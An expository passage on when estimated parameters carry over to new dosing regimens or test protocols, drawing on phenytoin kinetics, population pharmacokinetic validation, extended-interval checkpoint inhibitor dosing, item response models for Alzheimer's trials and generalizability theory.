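Blain, Mucklow and colleagues (1981), in *Pharmacokinetics of phenytoin in children*, made similar predictions for 40 children and 21 adults. The predictions correlated strongly with the concentrations observed after a change of dose, though this does not rule out an error common to all patients. Relative to body weight, the children's Vmax was more than twice the adults', but the difference largely disappeared after correction for relative liver size.

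Small measurement errors matter more as the dose approaches Vmax. If the laboratory had reported 15 milligrams per litre instead of 16 at the second dose, 400 milligrams, the doctor would have predicted 30 at 450 milligrams. A report of 17 would have led to a prediction of 44. Correct parameters would still apply at the new dose, but the doctor has only estimates of them, and an error of 1 milligram per litre at 400 milligrams becomes an error of 6 to 8 at 450.

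Population averages are a poor substitute for measuring the individual. In *Steady-State Pharmacokinetics of Phenytoin from Routinely Collected Patient Data*, Grasela, Sheiner and colleagues used data on 322 patients from Japan, England and Germany to estimate a Vmax of 415 milligrams a day and a Km of 5.7 milligrams per litre for a European man weighing 70 kilograms. These values imply a phenytoin concentration of 15 milligrams per litre at 300 milligrams a day. But even after adjustment for age and weight, Vmax varied between patients by 10 to 20% and Km by about 50%. On the same dose, a man whose Vmax is 15% below the typical value would reach 32 milligrams per litre, and one whose Vmax is 15% above it would reach 10.

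Genes account for some of this variation. *Update on the Genetic Polymorphisms of Drug-Metabolizing Enzymes in Antiepileptic Drug Therapy* describes a British analysis in which patients with one defective copy of the gene for the enzyme CYP2C9 needed about 13% less phenytoin, and those with two needed about 30% less. The review also reports that a second enzyme, CYP2C19, metabolises a larger share of the drug at high concentrations, when CYP2C9 is saturated. A single Vmax and Km therefore describe the combined activity of at least two enzymes, and their values could change at doses far from those used to estimate them.

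### What low doses cannot show

When the concentration is much lower than Km, the rate of removal is approximately linear, (Vmax / Km) · C, so the data determine only the ratio of the two parameters. Suppose one patient has a Vmax of 500 and a Km of 4, and another has a Vmax of 1,000 and a Km of 8. At 20 milligrams a day, their concentrations are 0.167 and 0.163 milligrams per litre, which few laboratories could tell apart. At 400 milligrams a day, the concentrations are 16 and 5.3 milligrams per litre.

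This resembles the trade-off between ability and difficulty in the Rasch model, but in pharmacology a different dose can resolve it. *Development and Validation of Open-Source R Package HMCtdm for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* reports poor estimates of phenytoin's parameters from concentrations after a single dose, when levels were relatively low. Data from patients at steady state substantially improved the estimates of Vmax, but those of Km remained biased.

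A test of dose proportionality at low doses would also miss the problem. Smith and colleagues give a formula for how much the AUC per milligram grows between two single injections of a drug with saturable removal. If the patient with a Vmax of 500 and a Km of 4 has a volume of distribution of 50 litres, doubling the dose from 20 to 40 milligrams multiplies the AUC by 2.1, which is well within the usual limits, but doubling it from 400 to 800 milligrams multiplies the AUC by 3.

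A linear model may still be useful for a limited purpose. Tanaka and colleagues used one for phenytoin after injections of fosphenytoin, which the body converts into phenytoin, to find suitable doses and infusion rates. But a model with no upper limit on how fast the body removes phenytoin cannot show the danger of taking 450 milligrams a day for months.

Some antibodies' pharmacokinetics look linear only at high doses. Kuester, Kovar and colleagues (2008), in *Population pharmacokinetic data analysis of three phase I studies of matuzumab*, found that the body removes this experimental cancer drug by two routes. One has a constant clearance of 14.6 millilitres an hour. The other becomes saturated, and its clearance falls from 104 millilitres an hour at very low concentrations to less than 1 at 1,000 milligrams per litre. At high concentrations the constant route accounts for nearly all clearance,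 so total clearance changes little with further increases in dose. The drug's half-life is 4.4 days at 20 milligrams per litre and 10.5 days at 1,000.

One set of population parameters described concentrations under all 11 dosing regimens that Kuester and colleagues analysed. This supports their equation over a wide range of doses, but it is weaker evidence about individuals because each patient received only one regimen.

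### Parameters that change during treatment

In the phenytoin example, returning to 300 milligrams a day would bring the concentration back to 6 milligrams per litre, unless the treatment had changed Vmax or Km. Some drugs cause *enzyme induction*, in which the liver makes more of the enzymes that remove a drug. Phenytoin can speed the removal of other medicines in this way. Crowley, Koup and colleagues (1987) used data from a study of its effect on the removal of theophylline, an asthma drug, in *Evaluation of a proposed method for phenytoin maintenance dose prediction*.

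In an invented example, a drug speeds up its own removal, and a patient's clearance rises from 5 to 7.5 litres an hour over three weeks. At 10 milligrams an hour, her concentration is at first 2 milligrams per litre. After three weeks, her doctor doubles the rate and finds a concentration of 2.67 instead of the 4 expected if clearance had stayed the same. The doctor cannot tell from these two measurements whether the higher dose or the passage of time raised her clearance. Going back to 10 milligrams an hour would help separate the two explanations. If the concentration soon settles at 2 again, clearance depends on the dose. If it settles at 1.33, clearance has changed since the first measurement.

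Checkpoint inhibitors are antibodies that help the immune system attack tumours, and the clearance of several of them falls during treatment. *Population pharmacokinetic characteristics of cemiplimab in patients with advanced malignancies* reports that clearance fell from 0.326 to 0.208 litres a day within 16 weeks, or by about 36%, and cites falls of between 17% and 42% for five similar drugs. The settled concentration of cemiplimab would therefore be about 57% higher than a prediction from the initial clearance. The researchers did not consider the change clinically meaningful, so a parameter estimated early in treatment can be wrong later without making the standard dose unsuitable.

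Such a drug can still have linear kinetics at any given moment. *Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer* reports that pembrolizumab, another of these antibodies, has linear kinetics between 0.3 and 10 milligrams per kilogram and that its clearance varies over time. Doubling the dose would double the concentration in patients at the same stage of treatment, but a clearance measured in the first week would not predict the concentration in the sixteenth week.

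The reason for the fall in clearance matters when researchers study whether higher concentrations help patients. *Exposure–response relationship of sintilimab in advanced gastric cancer* says that researchers generally attribute the fall to shrinking tumours and less inflammation. Clearance of cemiplimab fell by 39.5% in patients whose cancer responded to treatment and by 33.5% in the others, although these figures come from limited data. Recovery may therefore raise the concentration, which makes it look as if the higher concentration caused the recovery.

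When every patient gets the same dose, it is impossible to tell whether survival is related to drug concentration or to clearance, because only patients with low clearance have high concentrations. *Overall survival in metastatic melanoma correlates with pembrolizumab exposure* acknowledges this limitation in its data. It also cites an analysis by Turner and others of doses from 2 to 10 milligrams per kilogram, in which patients with high clearance had worse survival and a larger dose did not help. This suggests that clearance was partly a sign of how ill the patients were.

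Changes over years can be larger. In *Population Pharmacokinetics of Mycophenolic Acid in Renal Transplant Patients*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied a drug that prevents the immune system from rejecting a transplanted kidney. They estimated a typical apparent clearance of 23.4 litres an hour about a week after the operation and 10.3 litres an hour after 5.5 to 10 years. In their simulations, 1 gram of the precursor mycophenolate mofetil twice a day gave 59% of patients a suitable AUC at the early stage, but only 32% at the later one. A dose of 0.5 grams twice a day gave 9% of patients a suitable AUC at the early stage and 60% at the later one.

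But Wang and colleagues compared 51 patients at the early stage with 48 different patients at the later one, so they did not observe anyone's clearance fall. The early patients also had poorer kidney function, took much more steroid medication and received pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. The model's factor for transplant stage combines the effects of all these differences. Patients took the drug by mouth, so poorer absorption in the first week would also raise apparent clearance, even if their bodies removed the absorbed drug no faster. To predict how an individual's dose should change, researchers would need to follow the same patients over time.

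### The top of a dose-response curve

Pharmacologists also want to predict a drug's effect at a new dose. A common model has the same shape as the Michaelis-Menten equation:

Effect = Emax · D / (ED50 + D)

Emax is the largest effect the drug can have, and ED50 is the dose that produces half that effect. Here are two possible curves for an invented drug that lowers blood pressure, with effects in millimetres of mercury.

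| Daily dose (mg) | Emax = 20, ED50 = 100 | Emax = 40, ED50 = 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 15.0 | 23.1 |

Between 10 and 30 milligrams, the two curves differ by less than 0.2, even though one has twice the maximum effect of the other. If the change in blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10, a trial would need tens of thousands of patients on 30 milligrams to distinguish the curves reliably. About a dozen patients on 300 milligrams would be enough, if the assumed form of the curve is correct and researchers already know how much blood pressure changes without the drug.

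Emax and ED50 are both identifiable in principle, since only one pair of values would fit perfect measurements at all three low doses. In practice they are hard to estimate because raising both together barely changes the predictions at those doses. *Population Pharmacokinetics* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a warning sign called the condition number, which compares how well the data determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of parameters. A value above about 1,000 typically means that the data cannot support an estimate of at least one parameter.

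Data from high doses alone give little information about the dose at which a drug's effect would begin to fall. Turner and others found no relationship between pembrolizumab dose and survival from 2 to 10 milligrams per kilogram. If the drug's effect levels off as the dose rises, those doses may lie near the top of the curve, where even a fivefold change makes little difference.

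## How predictions for an untried dosing regimen are checked

A model of how patients handle a drug on one dosing regimen can produce predictions for any other, but those predictions can't be checked until patients have taken the drug on the new regimen. Even then, the comparison depends on how analysts estimate each patient's parameters, usually from a few blood samples.

### Estimates from a few blood samples

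In the population model, η is the logarithm of a patient's clearance divided by the typical clearance. Suppose a patient's own samples point to a value y, which contains some error. The usual method combines y with what the analyst knows about other patients, by choosing the η that minimises

(y − η)² / E + η² / B

Here E is the variance of the error in y, and B is the variance of η between patients. The first term penalises disagreement with the samples, and the second penalises departure from the typical patient. The minimum is at

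η = y · B / (B + E)

The estimate therefore differs from the average by only a fraction of the amount that the samples suggest. This is *shrinkage*, the same pull towards an average that Sočan described for test scores.

Suppose typical clearance is 5 litres an hour, B is 0.09 and E is 0.27, so the fraction is one quarter. If one patient's samples alone give a clearance of 3.7 and another's give 6.7, the estimates are 4.6 and 5.4, which are much closer together. With enough extra samples to reduce E to 0.03, the estimates would be 4.0 and 6.2.

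Shrinkage is sensible for a single patient, because an extreme result from a few samples is often partly error. But it can hide real differences between regimens when an analyst treats the estimates as data. Suppose a new regimen lowers every patient's clearance by 20%, and an analyst fits one model to patients on both regimens without a term for the regimen. If the estimates keep only a quarter of each patient's deviation from the population average, the average estimates on the two regimens will differ by only about 5%. A plot of individual clearances against regimen would look almost flat, although the drop is large enough to matter for dosing. The analyst can recover the full difference from the samples by adding a regimen effect to the population model.

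When samples are sparse, estimates also depend more on which model is used. Valadez, Harlan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive accuracy of population meropenem models in critically ill pneumonia patients*, applied seven published models of the antibiotic meropenem, one of them in two versions, to 74 blood samples from the same 17 patients, about four per patient. Average clearance was between 4.2 and 5.9 litres an hour in all eight versions, but average volume of distribution ranged from 13.2 to 37.2 litres.

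Part of this spread may come from differing definitions, since "volume" in a model with separate compartments for blood and tissues can refer to the first compartment alone. The rest probably arises because each model has its own structure and pulls the estimates towards its own typical patient. The disagreement would matter if doctors stopped giving the drug as infusions of about three hours, as these patients received it, and gave it another way. In a one-compartment model, a rapid injection of 1,000 milligrams would raise the concentration by 76 milligrams per litre with the smallest volume and by 27 with the largest. The models would disagree much less about the long-run average concentration, which depends only on clearance.

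### Variation from one occasion to the next

A patient's clearance can also differ between Monday and Thursday for no known reason. Pharmacometricians call this *inter-occasion variability* and give it a separate term:

CL = θ · exp(η + κ)

Each patient's η stays the same, while κ takes a new random value on each occasion. In a 1993 paper, Karlsson and Sheiner argued for including κ. If an analyst leaves it out, the variation it represents is counted as larger differences between patients or as measurement error, as Keutzer and Simonsson (2020) note in *Individualized Dosing With High Inter-Occasion Variability Is Correctly Handled*.

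The split between η and κ matters when a doctor uses one day's sample to choose the next dose. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing*, studied 92 children under three years old during the first 11 days after a liver transplant. Tacrolimus prevents rejection of the new liver, but too much is toxic. The variation in clearance between occasions, as a percentage of average clearance, was 124% on day 2, fell to 11% on days 5 and 6, and rose to 39% on days 9 to 11.

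In one child, the concentration just before the next dose, called the *trough*, was 1.0 nanogram per millilitre on day 2, but the model had predicted 3.4. A trough that low implied a clearance of 11.0 litres an hour, compared with 4.7 for a typical child with the same blood test results. On the logarithmic scale, the model attributed about three-quarters of this difference to the day and one quarter to the child, close to the ratio of the two variances (0.93 for day 2 and 0.32 for differences between children).

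To choose the next dose, Jung and colleagues reset κ to 0 and kept only the child's own share of the deviation. This gave a clearance of 5.8 litres an hour and, for a target trough of 10, a dose of 0.9 milligrams twice a day. If they had carried the whole deviation forward, their dosing formula would have given about 2.1 milligrams. With a clearance of 5.8, that dose would eventually produce a trough of about 24.

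Resetting κ assumes that one day's deviation is unrelated to the next day's. That is plausible for a late meal or a missed swallow, but a liver that works poorly on day 2 may still work poorly on day 3. The model accounts for this only to the extent that two blood tests of liver function detect it.

Jung and colleagues also tested how much earlier troughs improved forecasts of later ones. The table gives the average size of the error in nanograms per millilitre.

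| Trough to be forecast | Blood tests only | With day 2 trough | With day 2 and day 3 troughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 (62 children) | 4.0 | 3.2 | n/a |
| Day 4 (54 children) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Knowing the day 2 trough did little to improve predictions of the day 4 trough, which is expected if most of the deviation on day 2 was specific to that day. Even the best forecasts were off by 30% on average. Errors could be larger in new patients, because these children had also supplied the data for the model and the forecasts used blood tests from the same day as the trough.

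The study reports a shrinkage of 0.97 for the stable part of clearance. Jung and colleagues calculate this as 1 minus the standard deviation of the estimated η values divided by the standard deviation that the model gives for the true ones. A shrinkage of 0 means that the estimates vary as much as the patients do, and 1 means that they are all identical. At 0.97, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with the model's 0.56 for the true values. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's calculations for four children, whose estimates ranged from −0.64 to 0.21. But shrinkage is high because, with only one or two troughs in each period, it is hard to distinguish a child who always clears the drug quickly from one who happened to do so that day.

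Keutzer and Simonsson examined the same problem in a simulation, where they knew the right answer. They used a model of rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug, in which exposure varied by 25.8% between occasions and by 25.4% between patients. On an unchanged dose of 1,800 milligrams, the typical patient's daily AUC would fall between 122 and 331 milligram-hours per litre on 95% of occasions. A doctor who adjusted the dose after each measurement would mostly be responding to random variation.

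Keutzer and Simonsson then simulated 1,000 patients and compared the dose each method recommended with the dose the patient's true parameters required. When the model included κ during estimation but dropped it from the forecast, the middle 75% of errors ran from −14.6% to 0%. When the model ignored κ, they ran from −14.6% to +20%, so some patients would have received too much. They chose the 75% interval because the methods differed less on the more usual 95% interval, and this choice makes the advantage look larger than it might otherwise.

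A second sampling occasion reduced the average size of the dosing error from 13.3% to 5.6%, and a third reduced it only to 5.5%. At least two occasions are needed to tell a stable trait from a passing fluctuation. The errors would probably be larger in real patients, because the same model generated and analysed the data.

### Comparing observations with simulations

A *visual predictive check* tests whether a model can generate data that look like the real data. Jung and colleagues kept each child's actual doses, sampling times and blood test results, and simulated the whole study 1,000 times with new random values for η, κ and measurement error. In each simulated study, they found the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the concentrations in each period after the operation. This gave 1,000 values for each percentile in each period, and the middle 95% of them formed a band. All the percentiles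 of the real concentrations fell within these bands.

Patients in the same period may be on different doses, which would spread out their concentrations even if the model were perfect. Prediction correction removes this spread. Suppose the model predicts 5 for one child and 15 for another, the observed values are 6 and 18, and the median prediction for the period is 10. Multiplying each observation by 10 and dividing by its own prediction gives 12 for both. Both corrected values are 20% above the median prediction because each child's observed value was 20% above the prediction for that child.

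A model can pass such a check and still be of little use for an individual, because intervals with the right coverage may be wide. In the forecasts for day 3, the 90% prediction intervals contained 90.3% of the observed troughs both when the model used blood tests alone and when it also used the trough from day 2. Yet adding the day 2 trough reduced the average error from 4.0 to 3.2. Analysts therefore need to look at the size of the errors as well as the coverage.

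Another method, *normalised prediction distribution errors*, gives each observation a score. The analyst simulates each patient many times under that patient's own regimen. Samples from one patient tend to be high or low together, so the analyst uses the averages and covariances of the simulations to remove this correlation from both the real and the simulated concentrations. The analyst then finds the share of simulated values that lie below the observed one. The score is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability, so a share of 97.5% gives a score of 1.96.

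If the model is right, the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every regimen, which puts patients on 20 and 400 milligrams on the same scale. If the average score is 0 on the old regimen but 0.5 on the new one, the model predicts concentrations that are too low on the new regimen. This could happen if clearance falls as the dose rises. A standard deviation well above 1 would mean that patients on the new regimen vary more than the model predicts.

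These checks can test predictions for a new regimen only with observations from that regimen. A phenytoin model that assumes constant clearance could pass them at low doses and still fail badly at 450 milligrams a day.

### Testing a model on new patients

*External validation* uses patients who played no part in building the model. The analyst fixes all the population parameters at their published values and predicts each concentration from the new patient's doses and characteristics. The percentage error of each prediction is

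100 · (predicted − observed) / observed

The average of these errors measures bias, and the median of their absolute values measures imprecision. Valadez and colleagues decided in advance to accept a bias of up to 20% in either direction and an imprecision of up to 30%.

Six of the 17 patients were on continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock. For samples taken during dialysis, none of the five versions that accounted for dialysis met the criteria. Their predicted concentrations were, on average, 26% to 40% too low. For samples from the other patients, four of the eight versions met the criteria.

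Combining the two groups concealed some of these failures. Predictions from one model, by Reed and others, were on average 26.6% too low during dialysis and 18.7% too high without it, but these errors largely cancelled out, leaving an overall bias of −0.3%. A validation that covers several sets of conditions therefore needs a separate result for each.

The analyst can then use a patient's samples to estimate that patient's own parameters. After this step, every version met the criteria in both groups. In patients not on dialysis, imprecision was 12.8% for the version with the smallest average volume (13.2 litres) and 13.6% for the version with the largest (37.2 litres). Models can thus describe the same concentrations about equally well even when their volume estimates differ greatly. Success on the current regimen doesn't show which model to trust when the regimen changes.

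This second result is also weaker than it sounds, because the "predicted" concentrations had already been used to make the estimates. A stricter test would leave the later samples out of the estimates, as Jung and colleagues did when they forecast the next trough. Valadez and colleagues do not claim to have ranked the models definitively, because they studied so few patients at a single hospital. Several of these researchers had also helped develop two of the three models they found most consistent, though the patients in this test were new.

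### Longer intervals between infusions

Checkpoint inhibitors offer a large-scale test of predictions for untried dosing regimens. Companies first developed these drugs as infusions every two or three weeks, and later asked regulators to approve longer intervals based mainly on simulations.

If clearance is constant, doubling both the dose and the interval leaves the average concentration unchanged but makes the concentration swing more widely. For an invented drug with a half-life of four weeks in a one-compartment model, changing from one dose every two weeks to a double dose every four weeks lowers the trough by 17% and raises the peak by 17%. *Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer* describes a prediction, from a model of 3,817 patients, that 480 milligrams of nivolumab every four weeks would lower the trough by 16% and raise the peak by 45% compared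 with 3 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks. The larger rise in the peak is expected for a drug that needs a two-compartment model, because a fresh dose starts in the blood and spreads only gradually to other tissues.

The simulation study used the trough to judge whether the drug would still work and the peak to judge whether it would be safe. The 45% higher peak was still below the peak at 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks, a regimen patients had tolerated in earlier trials. Whether the peak looked acceptable therefore depended on which regimen it was compared with.

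A later trial, CheckMate 384, randomly assigned lung cancer patients who were already doing well on nivolumab to continue every two weeks or switch to every four. In an interim analysis of 329 patients, 80% of those treated every two weeks and 75% of those treated every four were alive without progression after six months. After a year, the figure was 53% in both groups. This supports the switch for patients whose cancer is under control, but it is weaker evidence for people starting treatment. It is also a weak test of the predicted concentrations, because most studies of nivolumab found that outcomes depend little on exposure to the drug within this range.

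For pembrolizumab, researchers built their model from 2,993 patients in five trials and simulated 400 milligrams every six weeks, which none of those patients had received. They predicted that about 0.5% of patients would have troughs below the lowest on 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks, and would stay below it for only three days on average. They judged this harmless because the body would need at least seven days at reduced concentrations to replace the receptors that the drug blocks.

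The FDA granted the regimen accelerated approval in April 2020. The oncology news site ecancer reports that the decision rested on the modelling, supported by interim results from patients on the new regimen. These came from the first 44 patients in cohort B of the KEYNOTE-555 trial. Their observed troughs were 18% lower than with 200 milligrams every three weeks, and 38.6% of them responded to treatment (95% confidence interval 24% to 55%).

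In *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma*, Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) report a response rate of 50.5% among all 101 patients in the cohort. They also report that the observed concentrations lay within the model's 90% prediction intervals, both in the first six weeks and in weeks 19 to 24, when concentrations had settled. In the later period, the average trough was 22% lower than with 200 milligrams and 4% higher than with 2 milligrams per kilogram, both given every three weeks. The average peak was 65% lower than with the highest-dose regimen tested.

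Checking whether observations fall within the prediction intervals is a lenient test of whether the predicted average is right. Suppose concentrations vary between patients by 40%. A 90% interval then runs from about half the typical value to nearly twice that value. If the real concentrations were all 20% lower than predicted, about 84% of them would still fall inside the interval. But with 73 patients, the average would be about five standard errors too low, which a comparison of averages would easily detect. Cohen and colleagues also show the predicted median and the individual observations on the same graph, which is more informative than knowing only that the observations lay within the intervals.

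Only 73 of the 101 patients had data for the later period. Patients whose cancer progressed tended to stop treatment. Because clearance partly reflects how ill a patient is, those who remained may have had lower clearance and higher drug concentrations than the full group would have had. As in the matuzumab trials, each patient also received only one regimen, so the results support the model's prediction for a population more than for an individual who switches regimens.

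The FDA has since issued guidance, *Pharmacokinetic-Based Criteria for Supporting Alternative Dosing Regimens* (2022), on how companies can use comparisons of drug concentrations to support new regimens of antibodies that block PD-1, the receptor that pembrolizumab and nivolumab target, or its partner PD-L1. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports that the guidance also covers combinations with other drugs, as long as the antibody's dose or schedule is the only proposed change. That restriction makes the prediction easier to trust, because changing the other drugs at the same time could alter how patients respond to the same concentration of the antibody.

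### Carrying test items into an Alzheimer's trial

Pharmacometric models can also describe a latent parameter that has no physical unit. *Improved Utilization of ADAS-Cog Assessment Data Through Item Response Theory* (Ueckert, Plan and colleagues, 2014) combines such a model with an item response model for the ADAS-Cog, which is used in trials of Alzheimer's drugs to test memory, language and other skills. Patients recall words, name objects and draw shapes, among other tasks. The latent parameter is *cognitive disability*, so a higher value means a greater chance of failing a task.

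Ueckert and colleagues first estimated 169 item parameters from the initial test results of 2,744 people in eight studies. They then fixed these parameters and applied them to 322 patients in the placebo group of another trial, who were due to take the test eight times over about 18 months of treatment and a short period after it. For patient i at time t, the model is

D_i(t) = D_i(0) + a_i · t

where D is disability and a is the patient's rate of decline. Both the starting point and the rate vary between patients, like clearance in a population model. The typical patient started at 0.95 and worsened by 0.35 a year, in units of the standard deviation of disability among the 2,744 people.

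On the test's own scale, the model's estimates were an average starting score of 22.7 and an increase of 4.3 points a year, compared with 22.5 and 4.1 in the trial's separate report. This agreement shows that item parameters from other studies could be used to convert the patients' disability into roughly the right total scores. But the starting level and the rate of decline came from the trial's own data, so the agreement does not show that the model could have forecast how fast patients would decline.

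Ueckert and colleagues also ran visual predictive checks with 200 simulated trials, for both the total score and individual items. The median total score fell outside the simulated band at the last visit. The model also fitted some items on naming objects and spoken language less well than the rest, which would not have been visible from the total score alone.

Fixing the item parameters assumes measurement invariance across studies and over time. A patient who has declined to a disability of 1.5 must have the same chance of failing each task as someone who was at 1.5 when first tested. Practice could violate this assumption, since a patient who has drawn the same cube seven times may find the eighth attempt easier. If practice made every item easier by 0.1 a year, the model would estimate a decline of 0.25 a year instead of 0.35 and fit the responses just as well. A comparison of drug and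 placebo would still be sound if practice helped both groups equally. It would be harder to interpret if the drug improved only memory for words, because the model treats all the tasks as measures of one disability.

In two of the original studies, patients did the word recognition task three times instead of once, so Ueckert and colleagues gave the task separate difficulty and discrimination parameters for those studies. They could make this correction because they knew how the procedure differed and had responses from patients who had gone through it.

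## The conditions under which parameters transfer

Ueckert and colleagues could correct for the repeated word task because their model assumed that repetition changed it in the same way for every patient. If some patients gained far more from the repetition than others, one correction would not suit them all. To see how much such differences matter, an analyst can write a subject's result under a protocol as a sum:

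X = μ + s + p + (sp) + e

Here μ is the mean over all subjects and protocols. The subject effect s is how far the subject's average over all protocols is above or below μ, and the protocol effect p is how far the protocol raises or lowers the average result. (sp) is the subject-by-protocol interaction, and the residual e is everything else, including chance.

Suppose essay marks average 50, and a pupil called Dana averages 8 marks more. Typing lowers the average pupil's mark by 4 but Dana's by only 1, so her interaction with typing is +3. A harsh examiner takes off another mark. Dana's typed essay gets 50 + 8 − 4 + 3 − 1 = 56.

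Dana's usual level is really 58, so a university that took it to be 56 would be wrong by the sum of the last three terms. If it only compared her with Eli, who also typed, the 4 marks would cancel, leaving the two pupils' interactions and residuals. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) apply this analysis to AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and stress that the effect cancels only if both subjects faced the same conditions. If Eli wrote by hand, the marks lost to typing would count against Dana alone.

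Whether pupil and protocol appear to interact depends on the scale. Taking away the calculator lowered the log-odds of success by 2 for Ana, Ben and Cleo alike, so on that scale there is only a protocol effect. But in percentage points Ben lost 46 and the other two lost 38, which looks like an interaction. The oral examination produced a real interaction. All three pupils have an ability of 1 when averaged over the written and oral tests, so every difference between them on either test comes from the interaction.

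### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts everything except the subject's true score into a single error term. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam separated the sources of error in their 1972 book, which set out *generalizability theory* (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). The investigator first decides which protocols are acceptable, and these form the *universe*. A subject's *universe score* is their average result over all of these protocols, μ + s. The investigator then measures how well a result from a few protocols reflects that average.

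Let V_s, V_p, V_sp and V_e be the variances of the four effects, with V_e referring to a single item. Suppose every subject takes the same n protocols, drawn at random from the universe, with k new items under each. The average of n independent effects has 1/n of the variance of one, so the subjects' average results vary by

V_s + V_sp / n + V_e / (nk)

The protocol effect is missing because it is the same for every subject. Only V_s would persist if the investigator drew new protocols and items, so the share that persists is

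Generalizability coefficient = V_s / (V_s + V_sp / n + V_e / (nk))

This is also roughly the correlation to expect between two such averages from different sets of protocols.

Adding items reduces only the last term. If V_s is 1 and V_sp is 0.5, the coefficient with unlimited items is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, under one protocol and 1 / 1.125, or 0.89, under four. The table compares these limits with the coefficients for a test of 20 items in total, assuming V_e is 2.

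| Protocols | 20 items in total | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Twenty items spread over two protocols are therefore better for ranking subjects than any number of items under one.

For absolute values, Brennan uses an *index of dependability*, which adds V_p / n to the denominator. If V_p is 1, then with unlimited items the index is only 0.40 under one protocol and 0.73 under four.

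Both figures also depend on who takes the test. If the interaction variance is still 0.5 but the subject variance is 4, the coefficient for one protocol is 0.89 instead of 0.67, although the protocol distorts each person's result as much as before. Brennan advises investigators to report the error variances alongside the coefficients because a coefficient alone does not show how large the errors are.

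A high coefficient can also overstate how well parameters transfer, because it concerns the average over the universe of protocols, and any particular new protocol has its own interaction with subjects. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.5, subjects' results under one protocol have a standard deviation of 1.22, even with unlimited items. The best prediction from one other protocol has a typical error of 0.91. Averaging four other protocols reduces this to 0.78, and no number of them can bring it below 0.71. A doctor or examiner who needs to predict results under one specific protocol therefore gains much less from the extra protocols than the rise in the coefficient from 0.67 to 0.89 suggests.

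### Projecting a design before using it

Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam proposed using the variances estimated in one study to design an efficient procedure for a later decision. The calculation for the later procedure, called a *decision study*, needs no new data because the analyst only changes n and k in the formula.

Brennan estimated the sources of variance in a performance assessment, in which raters judge how people carry out tasks. The variance between people was 0.298, smaller than the 0.493 for the interaction between people and tasks. Differences between raters were close to zero. Five tasks with three raters each would give a generalizability coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater each would give 0.82 with two-thirds as many ratings. Even unlimited raters could not raise the coefficient for five tasks above 0.75.

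The difference may be less extreme in other tests. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, invents a writing test in which the essay prompt also matters more than the rater. He concludes that the investigator should use as many prompts as possible and probably no more than three raters. With three prompts and two raters, the coefficient is 0.74.

That figure comes from treating the three prompts as a sample from many. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* explains that an analyst may instead treat the conditions as fixed. If the investigator cares only about these three prompts, a person's tendency to do well on them is part of what the test should measure. Brennan's coefficient then rises to 0.88 on the same data, but it applies only to those prompts. This resembles the case of the school that will always use the same five questions, where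 Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument against requiring invariance was strongest.

The projection assumes that future protocols come from the same universe and that the estimated variances are accurate. A study of two protocols provides only one difference, so it estimates very poorly how much protocols vary in general. The projection may also not apply to another population. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, cites Wilson and others' 2019 study of automated essay scoring, in which most writers needed two prompts per genre to reach a reliability of 0.90, but struggling writers needed four or five.

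Gui recommends checking the projections against results from real subsets of the available protocols. The protocols in Gui's study were 24 automated scoring systems applied to essays by 300 candidates. The index of dependability for single essays was 0.88 when their vocabulary was most predictable and 0.84 when it was least predictable. The difference is small, but the least predictable essays needed more scoring systems to reach the same target.

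### Six conditions for transfer

A decision study describes subjects and protocols in general, so an analyst has to check several other things before using one subject's estimate under a particular new protocol.

*The model must include the protocol as an input*, unless the protocol makes no difference. A model that assumes a constant clearance for phenytoin fails this condition because it leaves out the effect of the dose. An analyst can detect the omission by adding a protocol term and seeing whether the fit improves, or by checking whether the prediction errors average zero under each protocol. Pooling the protocols can hide the problem, as it did in the test of meropenem models, where errors in opposite directions cancelled.

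*The analyst must know the protocol's common effect, or have a way to link results from the two protocols.* Otherwise, every prediction could be wrong by the same amount. Agreement among anchor items does not rule out such a shift, but random assignment to protocols or testing some subjects under both can reveal it. If two sets of results have no subjects or items in common and no random assignment, the data cannot link them. Hardy and colleagues warn that a model may still produce an estimate then, but it will come from the model's assumptions.

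Even when the common effect is known exactly, predictions for individuals will be poor unless the interaction between subject and protocol is small. To measure this interaction, researchers can test the same subjects at least twice under each protocol, in varying order. Suppose two sittings under the same protocol correlate at 0.9, but sittings under different protocols correlate at only 0.6. Chance errors lower both correlations equally, so the gap comes from the interaction. Variances of 1 for subjects, 0.5 for the interaction and 0.17 for the residual in each sitting would produce these correlations. If each subject sits each protocol only once, the interaction cannot be distinguished from chance error.

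How small the interaction must be for parameters to transfer depends on the decision being made. An interaction with a standard deviation of 0.2 hardly affects a ranking of subjects whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1, but it could move a subject who is 0.1 above a safety threshold to below it.

*The new protocol should lie within the range of those already tried.* For a dose or a time limit, the range is numerical. Types of instruction or examination room have no such scale, so the analyst must judge whether the new protocol could have come from the same universe as the old ones. A model may fit every protocol in the data and fail outside them, as a linear model of phenytoin does at high doses. No analysis of the existing data can rule this out, but the analyst can test how well the model extrapolates by leaving out the most extreme protocol and predicting its results from the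 others. A failed prediction would be a clear warning against extrapolating, but even a successful one would only modestly support going beyond the protocols already tried.

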